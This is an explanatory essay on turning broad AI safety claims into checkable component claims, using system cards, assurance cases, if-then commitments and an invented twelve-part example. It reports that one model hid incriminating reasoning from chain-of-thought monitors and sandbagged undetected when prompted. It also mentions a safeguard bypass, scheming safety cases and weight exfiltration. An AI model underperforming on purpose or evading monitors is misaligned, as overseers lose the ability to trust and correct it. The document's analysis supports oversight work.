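# Splitting broad AI safety claims into parts that can be checked

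## What a broad safety claim is, and why it resists checking

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) routinely describe their systems as safe, responsible or trustworthy. Each of these words covers many separate assertions about the data a system learned from, how the company tested it, which safeguards surround it, and what happens after it harms someone. A customer, researcher or regulator outside the company can check some of those assertions but has to take others on trust, and a single word makes it hard to tell which are which. Researchers and regulators have therefore tried to split such claims up and check the parts.

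A typical claim dates from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". Mythos is the company's name for a class of very capable models that it had until then given only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. A reader could take the sentence in at least six ways:

- The model behaves well of its own accord. Anthropic reported that its automated tests found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or going along with misuse.
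- People cannot use it to do serious damage. Separate AI systems, known as classifiers, watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.
- Determined attackers cannot get round those classifiers. In over 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.
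- It will not hurt the person talking to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the launch records "some regressions" in the model's replies to users who discuss suicide and self-harm.
- Nobody can hijack it with hidden instructions while it works on a user's behalf. On one outside benchmark for such attacks the model had the best result yet.
- Releasing it does more good than harm, which is a judgement that no single test could settle.

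Evidence for one of these readings gives little support to the others. For example, the same underlying model had the best result yet on hijacking but did worse than before on self-harm.

A statement like Anthropic's is a *composite claim*, meaning that its truth depends on several separate assertions. A *component claim* is one of those assertions, stated so that it can be true or false on its own. "Nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of the bug bounty" is a component claim, since one documented universal jailbreak from that period would refute it. A *commitment* is a promise about future conduct, such as the voluntary promises that leading AI companies gave the White House in 2023. In the Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic promised to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, use it only for safety purposes, and then delete it "in almost all cases", but nobody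 could check on launch day whether it would. *Verification* means confirming with evidence that a specific claim is true or that a company has kept a specific commitment.

Most of these claims and commitments appear in two kinds of document. Developers publish a *system card* (also called a model card or model report) with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. The card for Fable 5 runs to more than 300 pages, on subjects from biological weapons to the model's own welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers much of the same ground, including training data, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A *safety framework* is a developer's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Roughly, the framework contains the commitments, and the card contains the claims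 about what the company did and found. The one-line description in a launch post summarizes both.

### Official lists of parts

Some of the umbrella words already have official lists of parts. One comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and one of its chapters, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

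- validity and reliability
- safety
- security against unauthorised access, and resilience when something unexpected happens
- accountability, and the transparency that it depends on
- explainability and interpretability, so that people can learn how and why the system reached a decision
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST treats validity and reliability (does the system do its intended job, and go on doing it?) as the base for the rest.

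"Safe" is thus one part of "trustworthy", and it has parts of its own. NIST takes its definition from an international technical specification, which says a safe system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A tester can't find that a system failed until somebody has defined those conditions by writing down who is using it, for what, and with which safeguards switched on. NIST also leaves the metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. That is probably unavoidable in guidance for every kind of AI system, since an error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender would be unacceptable in a medical device. But NIST has named properties without saying what would count as having them, so a developer can write a paragraph under each of the seven headings without making any claim that a test could contradict.

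NIST warns that addressing the seven characteristics one at a time will not ensure trustworthiness, because they trade off against each other and the whole is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It also says that all seven rarely apply in any one setting, so someone must first decide which weaknesses matter. The list may also change. NIST is revising the framework, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Deciding what counts as "trustworthy" is partly political, and a developer who claims to follow the framework should name the version.

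*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition of "responsible" AI development from Amanda Askell and colleagues: keeping the risk of harm "acceptably low". The steps include testing for safety and security during development, assessing social impact before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that falls short. An outsider with the right documents could establish whether the tests took place. Willingness to abandon a project is much harder to check, because it shows only when a company abandons one.

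### Four ways a bundled claim escapes checking

It is often unclear what a broad safety claim applies to. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights, the numbers that training produces, but have different safeguards. Anthropic called Fable 5 safe for general use and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners because it judged that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". So "safe" must describe a product made up of weights, classifiers, a fallback model and access rules, rather than the weights alone, and a tester needs to know which of these to test. For each evaluation in the card, Anthropic chose whether to run the model with or without the safeguards. It marked the choice, but a reader who misses the mark may misjudge whether a figure applies to the product customers use.

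Even the product is hard to define. Anthropic dealt with most of the self-harm problem by changing the standing instructions in its own app, which does not by itself help other companies that build on the model. The product can also change while its name stays the same, as it did when Anthropic replaced a Fable 5 classifier within weeks of launch. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) still describes one model under two names, with "strong" safeguards on one of them. Words like "responsible" broaden the claim further, to the whole company, whose good conduct on one project is weak evidence about the next.

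If a safety claim has no threshold, nobody can say how safe is safe enough. Developers often compare the model with another one instead. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship release that September, OpenAI described the model as "significantly more robust", "better aligned" and "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios, each time compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison can be checked, unlike a bare adjective, but it sets no minimum level of safety, and the verdict depends on the baseline. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5. A company could truthfully report either result alone. The evaluations can also change. Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations and put the model's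 results on the new versions in an appendix.

Graded terms such as "low" help little if outsiders can't measure the grades. The summary of the Fable 5 card at first put alignment risk at "low", and Anthropic corrected this two weeks later to "very low", to match the body of the document. An outsider could have caught the error by comparing the two passages, but hardly by testing the model. Developers can be more specific when they choose. OpenAI says a model has reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. But that definition sets a threshold for danger, and OpenAI was vaguer about its protections, which it said it had "significantly strengthened".

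A strong result on one part of a broad safety claim is sometimes taken as evidence for a weaker part. OpenAI made seven statements about Astra's safety. One is that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, based on a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Another is that its monitorability has decreased. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and Astra is less likely to put anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection. The fall in flags is less reassuring if the model has become better at leaving nothing to flag. OpenAI responds that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that it saw no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking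 reasoning. That is a fair point about how likely the behaviour is in ordinary use, but it does less to explain how anyone would notice it.

OpenAI published both findings side by side, but its broad claim leaves out the loss of monitorability. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* took its title from that claim. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* did point out that a model may score as better behaved while becoming harder to monitor.

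Finally, some claims can be defended against any finding. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government put export controls on it, having learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of its safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because it gave access only to routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do and which the safeguards had blocked out of caution. By Anthropic's account, government testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic may well have been right about the bypass, but nobody could tell whether it disproved the claim "safe for general use", because the company had not said beforehand what kind of bypass would make that claim false.

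Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. If this scale were in place before a launch, a developer could claim that no tester has found a jailbreak above a given score, and a single such jailbreak could refute the claim. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards now make Fable 5 "safer for general use", where the launch announcement had used "safe". The change may only be loose phrasing, but "safer" is almost impossible to refute if any of the model's safeguards work.

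### Where the demand for verifiable claims came from

The complaint is older than these models. In April 2019 researchers from universities, AI companies and civil society met in San Francisco to discuss trust in AI development, and a year later Brundage and colleagues from some 30 organisations published the resulting report. By then more than 80 AI organisations had announced ethical principles. These principles were not binding, it was often unclear what they required in practice, and outsiders had few ways to tell whether a company followed them, which contributed to accusations of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues pointed out that people who board an aeroplane trust its manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround it, not because of its publicity about safety.

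*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asked developers to make *verifiable claims*, which it defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which requires mathematical proof. The paper expected that most claims about AI could only be shown to be likely or unlikely. One reason for asking was fairness to the people AI affects, who deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Another was competition, since a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to cut corners itself. The paper also expected the public to raise its standards once it could check developers' claims.

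Brundage and colleagues gave six sample claims, some easier to check than others. An auditor can compare a developer's conduct with a document if the claim is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but has nothing to compare it with if the claim is "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests". Five of the six are commitments in the sense used here, and the other, that the developer's cloud services are secure, is about the present.

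To make such statements checkable they proposed ten measures in three families.

| Family | What it bears on | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | The incentives and conduct of the people who develop AI | Third-party audits; red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its flaws; bounties for reports of bias and safety flaws; sharing of incidents |
| Software | The properties of a particular system | Audit trails of development and deployment; interpretability research; privacy-preserving machine learning |
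| Hardware | Computing resources, and who has them | Secure chips; precise measurement of the computing power a project uses; computing power for academics who want to test companies' claims |

Several of these were experiments in 2020 and are now ordinary. The Fable 5 card alone reports red teaming, a bug bounty and tests by a government institute. Vagueness has been harder to fix, because better tools for gathering evidence do not help with a claim that no evidence could contradict. Brundage and colleagues already wrote in 2020 that claims about AI were often too vague to assess from public information. They did not think that every important claim could be verified, or that verification could replace government oversight. They expected that checking a high-level claim, such as that a company developed a system in line with its own principles and the law, would take many mechanisms at once.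 To combine the results, they looked to the assurance case, a structured argument from evidence up to a top claim, which engineers already used in aviation and nuclear power.

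## How to split a claim into parts, with a worked example

An assurance case links claims to evidence through arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects the two. For example, an argument explains why a set of test results should lead someone to accept a claim. Engineers call an assurance case a *safety case* if its top claim is about safety.

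It is easy to leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise one published framework for resting the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. Splitting a broad claim means writing the upper levels of a safety case: the top claim, the component claims under it, and the reason for thinking the component claims are enough to support it.

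### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw a case as a diagram. One notation for this, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), began at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines its symbols (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body). The main ones are:

- a rectangle for a *goal*, which holds exactly one claim
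- a parallelogram for a *strategy*, which describes how the goals below support the goal above
- a circle for a *solution*, which points to an item of evidence
- a *context* box, which defines a term or limits the scope
- an oval marked "A" for an *assumption*, which the author deliberately leaves without support
- a hollow diamond under any goal that the author has not yet developed

The standard illustrates a common mistake with a factory press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate, and the only support given is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. A reader can't see how the cage makes the press safe. The standard fixes this by adding a strategy (address every identified operating hazard) and an intermediate goal (the hazard of the machinery trapping the operator's hands is under control). The cage then supports the intermediate goal. The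 added layer also makes it obvious that the cage deals with one hazard and that the diagram doesn't yet cover any others.

An arrow from a goal to two sub-goals means that the goal is true if both sub-goals are, but drawing the arrow does not prove this. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends stating it as a separate claim. Its example is the claim that a software test was sound, which it splits into three parts: the method of judging results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software tested is the actual software. It then adds a "side claim" that these three parts cover every threat to the test's soundness. The side claim needs its own evidence, much as engineers need a hazard analysis to show that a list of hazards is complete.

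That side claim is a *residual claim*: the assertion, left over after splitting, that the listed parts together are enough for the original claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an author who can't yet support it write "something missing here" as a placeholder. They want every step eventually to be deductive, so that if the parts are true, the original claim must be true. The SCSC standard accepts that most assurance arguments only make their conclusions probable. The SCSC view is probably more realistic for AI, but a written residual claim is useful on either view because it shows critics what to challenge.

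### From "no catastrophe" to specific outcomes

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) adapts these methods to advanced AI. Its top claim is that a developer's AI systems "won't cause a catastrophe", meaning devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The developer first describes the setting, such as a chat service for 1,000 trial users, and everything it wants to deploy there, including the software and people around the models. It then replaces the abstract claim with a list of specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the systems' weights leaving the company's servers or the systems developing weapons of mass destruction.

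The developer can split each of these again. Weights might leave because an AI system copies them out or because outsiders steal them. Whether outsiders could steal them without help from the AI depends only on the thieves' abilities and the company's security, so an auditor can test that part by trying to break in, without first settling what "safe" means.

The remaining parts depend on which kind of argument the developer makes. Clymer and colleagues describe four, and compare the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond:

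- *Inability*: the robber is an infant who can't walk. The AI system could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting.
- *Control*: the robber is in jail. The system might be capable, but monitoring and restrictions stop it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the robber is strongly committed to the law. The system could cause the outcome but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- *Deference*: the manager of a security service vouches for the diamond. AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system safe.

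An inability argument alone needs six statements: (1) experts have identified the ways someone could cause the outcome; (2) they have designed safe "proxy tasks" that a system would have to manage before it could cause the outcome; (3) the system fails those tasks even after *fine-tuning* (extra training aimed at them); (4) fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has; (5) the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use; and (6) the experts are inventive enough compared with real attackers. A published test score supports only the third statement, and the other five need separate evidence.

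To keep the analysis manageable, the developer also divides the deployment into small subsystems, such as one AI agent and the classifier that watches it. This can hide dangers that arise only when subsystems interact. For example, a large group of AI systems might pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none could design alone. Clymer and colleagues therefore end with a separate step on interactions between subsystems, which in effect checks part of the residual claim.

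Feakins and colleagues object that this line of work concentrates on the decision to deploy. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, not because test flights didn't crash. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a formality that approves a finished product. Clymer and colleagues do ask auditors to keep checking a case after release, and say that their framework could extend to decisions about training, but they do not work out how. A list of parts should therefore cover how the developer built the system and what happens after something goes wrong.

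### The procedure in six steps

In 2026 a team of six reviewers spent about one day a week each for three months examining a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case argues that the model can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case as unusually explicit but reports that the reviewers could not tell what some of its main terms covered. The steps below draw on the reviewers' difficulties and on other recent work.

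1. *Fix the object and its version.* Say whether the claim covers the weights alone or also the filters, memory and tools around them, where the system will run, and until when the claim holds. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" included such additions. Nor could they tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The version matters because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a supplier can update a model without telling the companies that build on it.

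2. *Name the harm and the people exposed to it.* DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere the company had written that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers needed some definition, so they adopted their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

3. *List what must be true for the claim to hold.* It helps to work backwards from the harm and ask how it could come about. DeepMind had reasoned that severe harm would take both the stealth of a top human expert and *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. The reviewers looked for severe harms that took no stealth at all. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.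 In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after sending out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion line. But the CrowdStrike case does count against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

4. *Rewrite each item with a threshold, conditions, a date, a responsible party and the evidence that would be enough.* Each item should make one claim. The SCSC standard warns that a second verb often signals a second claim, and that words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "timely" mean almost nothing until the author defines them.

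5. *Name who could check it.* For some items this is anyone with an account, and for others it is an auditor with access to the company's records. If no outsider could check an item, it stays on the list, marked as something that readers must take on trust.

6. *State the residual claim.* Write a sentence saying that the listed items are together enough for the original claim, and give whatever support there is for it.

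Most of the work is in the fourth step, and a developer can't complete it just by answering a questionnaire. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 fact sheets in which AI vendors answered 23 open-ended questions from a coalition of US state and local governments. They also interviewed 19 people who wrote or used such sheets. Although the questions divided the subject into parts, including data, evaluation and governance, the answers often lacked the detail a buyer would need to judge a system, partly because vendors treated the sheets as marketing or as a low-risk formality. A vendor can answer "How do you evaluate your system?" with general reassurance, but this is harder when the vendor has to complete a sentence with blanks for the threshold and the date.

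*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a similar six-part test with a scoring rubric, and makes the useful addition of asking what decision follows from the claim. A threshold only describes the model, and protects no one, if the developer would release the model whether or not it met the threshold. Samadi also separates the quality of a document from confidence in its evidence, since a precise claim may rest on data that no outsider has seen.

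How much evidence is enough? Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence should do more than fit the claim. It should be much likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure that they discuss, by the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares the probability of evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

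The measure is near 0 for worthless evidence, near 1 for strong evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and a critic thinks the figure is 90%. If a tester sends five such requests, the chance that the filter blocks them all is 77% if the developer is right and 59% if the critic is right, so five blocked requests give a measure of only 0.13. Fifty blocked requests in a row would give 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend judging the strength of evidence roughly rather than calculating exact numbers. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found that weighing evidence this way made them examine it from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful".

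### Commitments in if-then form

A commitment needs different wording, because when a company makes one there is no conduct yet to measure. In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published a primer on *if-then commitments* by someone who helped develop the idea. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or further development until it does. In the primer's main example, the "if" is that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

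The "if" and the "then" need separate tests. The ideal test of the "if" would ask people without expertise to build the weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes, from laboratory work with harmless materials down to written questions about biology. A model that fails an easy substitute is probably far from the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it. The primer therefore allows for a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near. To test the "then", experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and the safeguards count as sufficient only if the experts fail.

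Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this form in 2023. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it said the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, but that capability levels fixed in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available before the studies ended. The new version replaced some hard commitments with regular risk reports and public goals, on which the company grades its own progress.

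Besides ambiguity, Anthropic cited safeguards that no company could put in place alone and a political climate hostile to regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research institute, considered honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has the public goals and the risk reports.

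Defining the trigger as a result on a named test, instead of as a capability, reduces the ambiguity because two people can then agree on whether it has occurred. But the test may measure the wrong thing, so the residual claim has to include the assumption that the test tracks the real danger.

### Working backwards from a system card

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues started with the claims and worked back to the requirement each one seemed to serve. They used the roughly 60-page system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and one in machine learning, marked every statement about what the system could or could not do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. They then met with a third expert for about ten hours over three weeks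 and settled on a list of 74 claims. The annotators drafted a requirement from each claim, and the group merged and reworded the drafts until 22 remained, none of which OpenAI had written down as a requirement.

The 74 claims were spread very unevenly across the 22 requirements. One requirement, that GPT-5 should have little or no chemical or biological weapons capability, had 29 of them. The only evidence for "GPT-5 shall be fair" was a single benchmark for social bias, and the card did not define fairness. The researchers found no supporting evidence for the requirement that OpenAI should continue research on users' emotional dependency. Nine of the requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models.

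The annotators also drew the weapons requirement as a diagram, in a simpler notation than GSN, and found a difference that the card's prose had obscured. OpenAI discusses chemical and biological risks together, but the case on chemical risks consisted of one threshold assessment plus the safeguards, while the case on biological risks had three further lines of support. Safeguards accounted for half of the evidence on this requirement, so the case would lose much of its support if they failed. Across the whole card, many claims served several requirements, and a change to one claim could affect as many as ten.

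The study covers a single card, although it reports that the results match the same team's earlier look at cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 22 requirements were inferred without interviewing the people who wrote the card, so some may be wrong. For example, one is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", yet OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks self-improvement as a danger. The study also does not report how often the two annotators agreed before they met, which would have shown how much the result depends on who does the splitting.

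### "Model M is safe to release" in twelve parts

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A developer plans to release Model M and announces that it is safe to release.

The claim covers version 1.2 of M together with its misuse filter, as the public will use it from 1 March 2027. It holds until 1 September 2027 or the next version, whichever comes first. The developer names two harms: death or serious injury to which M's answers contribute, and the use of people's writing or private conversations against their wishes. The people exposed are M's users, anyone whose text might enter the training data, and bystanders. The list below splits the claim into twelve parts, three each on data, testing, safeguards and remedies.

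| Part | What must be true | Who answers for it | Evidence that would be enough | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources listed | By 1 March 2027 the developer publishes a list of every source that supplied more than 0.1% of the training text | Head of data | The list, and records of what went into training | An auditor with the records |
| 2. Opt-outs honoured | The training text has no page from a website that carried a machine-readable opt-out on the day of collection | Head of data | A search for pages from 1,000 opted-out sites, chosen at random by an auditor, finds none | An auditor who can search the training text |
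| 3. Customer chats excluded | The training text has no customer conversations | Head of privacy | Records of data flows, and a search that finds none of 500 test chats that an auditor planted before training | The same auditor |
| 4. Released version tested | The weights and filter settings in public use on 1 March are identical to those that the outside tester examined in February | Head of testing | Matching digital fingerprints of both | An auditor who takes both fingerprints |
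| 5. Score under the threshold | In February, with the filter off and after fine-tuning, M gets at most 20 of 100 questions right on a named test of weapons knowledge | Head of testing | All the answers, and the marking guide | An outside tester with unfiltered access |
| 6. Tester free to publish | From 1 February a contract lets the outside tester publish any result without approval, after a delay of at most 30 days | Chief lawyer | The signed contract | The tester, or anyone if the contract is public |
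| 7. Filter on all public traffic | From 1 March every public request passes through the filter before M answers | Head of safeguards | A month of logs in which every request has a matching filter decision | An auditor with the logs |
| 8. Block rate | In February the filter blocks at least 95% of 2,000 harmful requests that the outside tester wrote and the developer has not seen | Head of safeguards | The requests and the results | The outside tester |
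| 9. Restricted weight access | From 1 February at most 25 named employees can copy the weights | Head of security | The access list and log, and failed attempts to copy the weights from other staff accounts | A security auditor |
| 10. Reply deadline | From 1 March the developer answers every report of harm within 10 working days, with a decision and a reason | Head of user support | Dated reports and answers | Each person who reports, and an auditor for the total |
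| 11. Incident disclosure deadline | If M contributes to a death or serious injury, the developer publishes an account within 15 days of learning of it | Chief executive | The internal incident log, set beside the publication dates | An auditor, or a journalist who finds an unpublished incident |
| 12. Withdrawal trigger | If the tester's monthly repeat of the test in part 8 gives a result below 80%, the developer suspends public access within 24 hours, until the result is 95% again | Chief executive | The tester's dated results, and the status of the service | The tester for the result, and anyone for the suspension |

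The last three parts are commitments, and part 12 is an if-then commitment triggered by a test result. If the block rate fell to 85%, part 8 would be false, but M would stay available. A reader who thinks this is too lenient can object to a specific figure. Some parts are easier to refute than to confirm. A user could disprove part 7 by finding a way to reach M without the filter, but confirming it requires the logs.

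The residual claim is that, if parts 1 to 12 hold, the public release of version 1.2 does not expose anyone to an unacceptable risk of the two named harms. The chance that all twelve parts hold can be much lower than the chance that any one of them does. An obvious weakness of the residual claim is that none of the twelve parts covers how M replies to someone who is thinking about suicide, even though the named harms include death and serious injury to users.

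Safety engineers call such a doubt a *defeater*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it. "Model M is safe to release" would therefore be unsupported even if all twelve parts were true. The developer could add a thirteenth part with a test of such conversations, narrow the top claim to weapons and personal data, or record the gap as a doubt it has decided to accept. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording these decisions, with fields for the claim, why the doubt matters, who reviewed it, when and where the problem arises, and what risk remains after any response.

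### Telling a good split from a bad one

In a good split, each part can be false while all the others are true. The way to test this is to describe such a situation for each part. Parts 7 and 8 in the example pass because the filter could cover all traffic but block only 60% of harmful requests, or block 98% but miss one route into the model. Parts that pass may still share a weakness. For instance, an auditor with a faulty search tool could wrongly confirm both part 2 and part 3.

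Two readers who assess the same evidence separately should also reach the same verdict on a part. Part 10 would fail this test if it required only an "answer", because readers would disagree about whether an automatic acknowledgement counts, so it requires a decision and a reason. The residual claim should be written down so that readers can challenge it.

Suppose the developer had covered M's safeguards with these three statements instead:

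- M has an effective filter on all relevant traffic.
- M's safeguards block harmful requests.
- We store M securely.

A weak filter would make both of the first two parts false, so they are not separate. The first part also makes two claims, one about the filter's strength and one about its coverage, so someone who learned that it was false would not know which claim had failed. "Effective", "relevant" and "securely" are undefined, so each reader has to choose a standard for them.

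The repair separates coverage from strength, in parts 7 and 8, and replaces "harmful requests" with a set of 2,000 requests that an outside tester wrote. Part 9 replaces "securely" with a limit on how many employees can copy the weights. This is clearer than the third statement but also narrower, because it does not cover a thief who breaks in from outside. The developer must either add a part on break-ins or defend leaving them out as part of the residual claim.

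## What outsiders can check at each level of access

Checking most of the twelve parts of "Model M is safe to release" requires seeing something the public can't, such as the training text, a month of logs, or the model with its filter switched off. An outsider's *access level* is how much of the system they can see. A claim that is easy to check at one level may be impossible to check at another.

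### Four levels of access

| Access level | What the checker sees | Claims it can confirm | Claims it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The system's answers to the checker's own requests | The model can do a certain task; it fails on fewer than a stated share of a defined set of requests | The filter covers every route into the model; nobody can get a certain kind of answer |
| Documents | System cards, contracts, policies, records of tests and incidents | The developer ran a certain test, signed a certain contract or met a deadline, if the records are genuine | Any claim that the developer's own records contradict |
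| Partial internals | Some of the logs, or some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it works on an answer) | Every request in the logs passed through the filter | The model shows no internal sign of a known kind of deception |
| Full internals | The weights, the training data and the records of training | The training text has no pages from a given website; the released version is the tested one | The model can't do a certain task even after extra training |

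Anyone with an account can confirm that a model has a capability by getting it to succeed once. Failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because a better prompt or more training might have succeeded. Testers can also put an upper bound on how often something happens. If 300 requests drawn at random from a defined collection produce no harmful answers, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers for that collection is below 1%. But attackers don't choose their requests at random, so this result is poor evidence about what they could achieve. Even with the model's filter turned off, testers still see only its outputs.

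Documents are the best evidence for claims about what a company did. Nobody could learn from Model M's weights, for example, whether the outside tester's contract allows publication. However, the developer usually wrote the documents, and finding them consistent doesn't show that they are accurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses this problem for disclosures about training data, which outsiders still can't reliably verify through access to the model. Privacy and consumer protection agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate complaints. The paper recommends that lawmakers not require unverifiable disclosures unless they also set up a way to verify them.

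Developers usually grant partial access under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure facility, and its value depends on which part they share. For example, logs of the filter's decisions don't help an auditor who needs to search the training text.

### How much readers can check from documents

Two studies presented at workshops of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 measured how far readers could check developers' claims using published documents. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using a six-field rubric to score whether a reader could reproduce each claim from only what the developer had released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the developer's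 evaluation setting. A developer could fix the first two in its next system card without giving outsiders access to the model.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. Mahule found that 38.1% of the claims were well supported (interval 33.5% to 42.8%), 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

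Chaudhury asked whether a reader could reproduce a claim, while Mahule asked how well the evidence supported it, so their results don't show that Mahule's documents were nearly twice as good. A card that describes a private test in detail might score well with Mahule and badly with Chaudhury. They also studied different documents. Chaudhury looked at what leading developers publish about their own models, whereas Mahule mixed cards from a site open to almost anyone with reports by an outside benchmarking team. Chaudhury's sample of 61 claims is also small. Even if Chaudhury had drawn them at random, the 95% interval around the 21% would run from about 13% to 33%.

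Neither study measured how many claims were true. A developer may have run an excellent test and described it badly.

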